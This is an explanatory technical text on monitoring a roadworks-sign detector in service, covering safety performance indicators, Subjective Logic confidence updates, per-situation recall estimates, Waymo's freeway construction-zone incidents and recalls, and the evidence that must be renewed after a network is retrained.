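An approval authority judges the construction-sign detector on tests completed before its decision. The network's weights then stay fixed while its operating conditions change. A road authority may redesign its warning signs, crews may switch from panels to cones, and stone chips slowly roughen the windscreen in front of the camera. The University of York's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* warns that parts of a safety case written during development may turn out to be incorrect, inapplicable or insufficient in operation. It therefore treats updating the safety case in service as essential.

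Another reason to keep collecting evidence is that confirming the target of one overlooked roadworks entry in 100,000 takes three million hours of driving, which no team can complete before the first sale. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving itself for 400 hours a year, accumulates those hours in nine months, but customers and road workers are exposed to the risk while the evidence is being collected.

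ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on measures during operation. The team plans the monitoring before release and keeps its datasets up to date afterwards. A modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to the road. The project has to choose its own thresholds, as it does for recall.

### Leading and lagging indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is more specific about how to connect field data to the safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) summarises the standard's approach, in which an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is sound. To check this in service, the team attaches safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence against the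 associated claim. An ordinary performance figure, such as average trip length, can get worse without contradicting the safety argument.

Lagging safety performance indicators (SPIs) count events that have already happened, such as accidents, system failures or driver interventions. Leading SPIs are meant to give earlier warning, for example when the number of low-confidence classifications rises.

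Lagging SPIs measure the outcomes people care about, such as collisions, but they can be very slow to reveal a problem. The fleet of 10,000 cars enters roadworks 400,000 times a year. If the detector just meets its target, it overlooks the roadworks on four of those entries. If one in 100 of these misses ends in a collision, the fleet has one such collision every 25 years on average. Even if the detector became ten times worse, the first collision would still take two and a half years on average. A leading SPI, such as the rate of low-confidence classifications, could show the change within days, but the team has to assume that it is connected to safety. That rate may also rise every November simply because the light is poor.

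In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic way to choose SPIs. They first record how uncertain each claim is, using Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to Subjective Logic and also leaves part of the belief uncommitted. They then look for defeaters and derive SPIs from them. Their case study is a construction zone assist. The same steps could produce the following for the sign detector.

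| Claim | Defeater | SPI | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training images show every construction sign in use | A road authority introduces a new design | Share of signs named with low confidence, by country and month | Leading |
| The tracker confirms signs early enough for a handover | Scratches on the windscreen shorten the camera's range | Share of signs confirmed too late | Leading |
| The backup channels fail independently | Two channels rely on the same outdated map | Share of roadworks that only one channel reports | Leading |
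| The car overlooks at most one entry in 100,000 | A cause that nobody thought of | Entries with the driving function still on | Lagging |

Laxman and colleagues argue that SPIs on detailed sub-claims can reveal a problem before a dangerous event occurs. But these SPIs can detect only defeaters that someone has thought of, so the team still needs the slow, lagging SPI on the top claim.

### The cone detector in simulation

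Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS show how a safety performance indicator (SPI) might change confidence in a claim. Their example is a construction zone assist that recognises motorway roadworks, in which they monitor a YOLOv8 network that detects traffic cones. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The researchers used Subjective Logic to convert these counts into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality.

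They drove the system through construction sites in the CARLA simulator, where a monitor did the following:

1. In each frame, it counted the cones within a set distance and the number that the network had missed.
2. If the network had missed at least half of them, the frame counted as a violation.
3. After ten frames, it converted the result into an opinion. Eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12.
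4. It used this opinion to update the confidence in the claim about the network's performance.

The monitor is lenient in two ways. First, a network that missed two of every five cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though its recall would be only 60%. Fixing this requires a threshold that the team derives from the claim. Second, the published procedure counts a frame without cones as a good one, so an hour on a motorway without cones would raise confidence in the cone detector. Skipping such frames would easily fix this.

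### Slow gains and immediate losses

The update has two parts. The first adds the new frames to the old evidence, as an ordinary Bayesian calculation would. The second is a penalty that moves some of the belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. If the penalty is directly proportional to the disbelief in the ten-frame window, it works like this:

new belief = b · (1 − d_w)

new disbelief = d + b · d_w

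Here b and d are the belief and disbelief after the first part, and d_w is the disbelief from the window. If the window has no violations, d_w is zero, so there is no penalty and only the gradual gain remains.

The test counts show the reason for the penalty. The table starts with the 2,334 cones found and 106 missed, leaves out the extra uncertainty, and adds one window of ten frames.

| Violations among the ten frames | Belief after an ordinary update | Belief with the penalty |
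|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 15.9% |

With ordinary updating, if the network missed most of the cones in ten consecutive frames, belief would drop by less than half a percentage point, because thousands of earlier observations outweigh the new ones. Herd and Heinemann consider this too slow. They think a violation calls for prompt action, while the absence of violations is only weak evidence that accumulates over time.

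The reported curves show that the formulas behave as their designers intended. In one scenario the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped at once and then recovered slowly, ending lower than it started but less uncertain. In a stretch without violations, belief rose gradually. A short night-time drive left considerable uncertainty because it supplied too few frames. A different experiment would be needed to show whether the alarms would come early enough to prevent an accident.

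### What the departure from Bayesian updating costs

With the penalty applied, the belief no longer estimates how often the network succeeds. Suppose 1% of frames are violations, scattered at random. After an hour at 30 frames per second, an ordinary count would put the share of good frames at about 99%, but the penalized belief would be about 1%. Each violation removes a fixed share of all the accumulated evidence, while each good frame adds only one observation, so the losses outweigh the gains over a long drive. Gradually discounting old evidence, which Herd and Heinemann leave to future work, would reduce this effect.

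Recovery time also grows with the size of the original test, which wrongly penalizes teams that test more thoroughly. Starting from the test counts, belief takes about 4,400 clean frames, or two and a half minutes, to recover from one violation. If the original test had included ten times as many cones, recovery would take about ten times as long.

A violation at the end of a drive also lowers the final belief more than the same violation at the beginning. This makes sense for an alarm in one car, but a manufacturer that collects data from thousands of cars would get a different result depending on which car's data it processed last.

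The rule rightly reacts more strongly when violations cluster. Ten violations reduce belief to 16% if they fall in one window, but only to about 40% if they are spread over separate windows. Clustered misses are more dangerous because the tracker can bridge a single bad frame but not ten. However, the method assumes that successive windows are independent. At 30 frames per second, each window covers only a third of a second, so the same hidden cones will often appear in the next window.

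The number is therefore useful as an alarm level but should not be used to calculate crash rates. Herd and Heinemann would use it in much the same way. Fleet operators could restrict certain scenarios or add human oversight when disbelief passes a limit and stays there long enough to rule out a brief disturbance. Auditors would get periodic summaries. The team should also keep an ordinary count of how many construction signs the detector finds, to check the claim that it finds 98% of them.

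### Counting misses on real roads

The monitor in the simulator could look up the position of every cone. On a real motorway it has no such list, and the detector cannot count the signs it has missed. A team can use several partial substitutes for the list.

The cheapest way to gather this evidence is to work backwards from each detection. If the detector first reports a sign at 40 metres, software can check stored frames from further away in which the sign was already visible. This measures late detections well but misses signs the detector never found.

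Comparing reports from different cars can reveal some missed signs. If 97 of 100 cars that pass the same spot report a sign, the other three probably missed it, unless a crew put it up or took it down between passes. But all the cars carry the same network, so all 100 may miss a sign with an unfamiliar design, and the fleet data will then contain no record of it.

A second channel in the same car has a similar limit. Suppose a detector and a barrier-recognition channel each miss about 20 of 1,000 roadworks, including about 2 that both miss. The barrier channel finds 980, and the detector misses about 18 of those, so its measured miss rate is 1.8%, close to the true 2%. But the car as a whole fails only at the roadworks that both channels miss, and these never appear in the comparison. Such field data can therefore confirm how well each channel performs, but can't show how often both fail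 together.

The team needs a source outside the car to find the joint misses. Road authorities' notices would work if they were accurate, but in Berlin they often were not. People can watch randomly chosen recordings, but at one roadworks entry per ten hours, finding 1,000 entries would take 10,000 hours of video. Selecting drives in which the driver braked or took over without a request is more efficient, because an attentive driver often notices what the detector missed. That sample overrepresents problems, so it is useful for finding causes but unsuitable for estimating a rate.

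Teams can collect much of this evidence before the function goes live by running the detector in shadow mode, in which it processes real camera images but its output does not affect the car. The human driver's behaviour then serves as a reference, though an imperfect one because drivers also miss signs.

### One estimate for each driving situation

A single miss rate from the field depends on the mix of conditions in which people happen to drive. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate Subjective Logic opinion for each. New evidence changes only the opinions for the situations in which it may have arisen. If the car is 80% sure that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. The method calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

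They tested it with a YOLOv12 network and BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. The results for pedestrians were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The low recall in fog barely affects the pooled figure. Removing all 22 foggy pedestrians would raise overall recall by only 0.04 percentage points. The foggy estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 44%, and that interval assumes the 22 pedestrians are independent, although they may come from only a few images. Still, the whole interval lies below the recall in clear daylight, so an engineer has good reason to collect more foggy images or exclude fog from the ODD.

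CUBICS gives the same overall figure as simple pooling, 65%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. Some of the extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data, and some from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

Small samples are sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the weather-recognition software labels 22 clear-day pedestrians, half a percent of the total, as seen in fog at dawn. The network detected about 14 of them, so the estimate for fog at dawn rises from 25% to 44%. Herd and colleagues tested such errors and conclude that they mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce overconfident results. That conclusion is too favourable for rare situations. By the method's own formula, the extra 22 observations would also cut the uncertainty roughly in half, so the estimate would appear more certain despite being less accurate.

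The researchers also acknowledge that the number of situations multiplies with each new condition, as it did with the training images, and that the method cannot account for a situation nobody defined. Dividing the data only by weather and time of day, for example, groups closed lanes with open ones.

### Waymo's freeway closures

A fleet of driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail in particular situations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the American robotaxi operator's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another had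 tried to get around police cars holding back traffic.

Waymo described the failures in a recall filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that covers 3,871 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In six events in Phoenix in April, the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says that in May the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

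Only the April events are clearly failures to recognise signs, and the signs missed were ramp closure signs rather than general roadworks warnings. In May, a perfect sign detector might not have helped if the planning software ranked the closure below another danger. The reports on the November entries give no technical cause.

Waymo stopped freeway driving in May and began updating the software on 16 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and passenger rides followed gradually from late July. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the DMV's statement that the November entries into construction zones happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".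 The department called the freeway operations an imminent hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment.

Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order was a new restriction in Waymo's deployment permit. It applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Later in November, the company filed another recall. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times before the recall and that the filing contained no final remedy.

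The crash statistics are consistent with the ban. According to Waymo, none of the November incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't affect the 82% reduction. Even crashes at roadworks would barely change it. If roadworks made up one mile in 1,000, and the cars had ten times the average human rate of injury crashes there, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

An outside study found similar differences between places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). None of these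 figures is a safety performance indicator (SPI) for roadworks. A suitable SPI would divide the number of closures the cars wrongly entered by the number they encountered, with a threshold taken from the safety argument.

### When a retrained network needs new evidence

Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that another problem with the 270 million miles is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. The cars that recorded many of those miles may therefore differ from the ones on the road today.

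The sign detector has the same problem after every retraining. Suppose the old network processed a million frames without failure, and the new one fails on 100 of its first 10,000. The combined failure rate is about 0.01%, although the new network fails on 1% of frames. CUBICS in its present form would combine the results this way, because it never discounts old observations. The simplest protection is to start a new count with each version and treat the old results as background information with limited weight.

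Not all the evidence expires at once. What the team has to renew depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with additional images | Hazard analysis, frequency of roadworks | Checks on the new data, all test results for the network, thresholds of monitors that read its internal values |
| Compression for a different processor | Hazard analysis, data checks | Comparison of both versions on the same images, timing, tests wherever the outputs differ |
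| New camera or mounting position | Hazard analysis | Match between the images and the camera, detection range, test results |
| New country or higher top speed | Tests of the unchanged code | Hazard analysis, takeover distances, data, test results |
| New sign design on the roads, same network | Results for the old signs | Data requirements, tests with the new sign |

The case in the last row is easy to overlook because nobody has modified the car. A rule that requires new evidence only after a software update would miss it, but a leading SPI might catch it.

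If the manufacturer has stored recordings of earlier roadworks, it can renew the test results without driving another three million hours. It can run both networks on the recordings and look for signs that the old network found and the new one misses. The new network's miss rate cannot exceed the old one's plus the rate of these new misses. People need to examine only the recordings on which the networks disagree, so most recordings don't need labels. To show that new misses occur in at most one entry in 100,000, the manufacturer still needs about 300,000 independent entries without a new miss, but a data centre can process them in far less time than a fleet would take to drive them.

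This only works if the team established the old network's miss rate and nobody used the recordings for training or for choosing among candidate networks. The team should also compare each new version with the one it measured on the road. If it compares each version only with its predecessor, the permitted new misses add up, and after five updates the limit has grown by five in 100,000.

Recordings cannot test how the car responds to the detector's output, because a car that slows down earlier sees different images afterwards. A changed planning rule, like the one in Waymo's June update, therefore needs simulation and new driving. If the old software wrongly entered one in 1,000 of the closures it met, the new version would have to meet about 3,000 independent closures without entering any to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better. Before Waymo's cars may return to freeways, the company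 has to convince the DMV that they notice roadworks and emergency vehicles and react to them safely. The DMV's conditions, as ABC News reports them, include no required number of closures.
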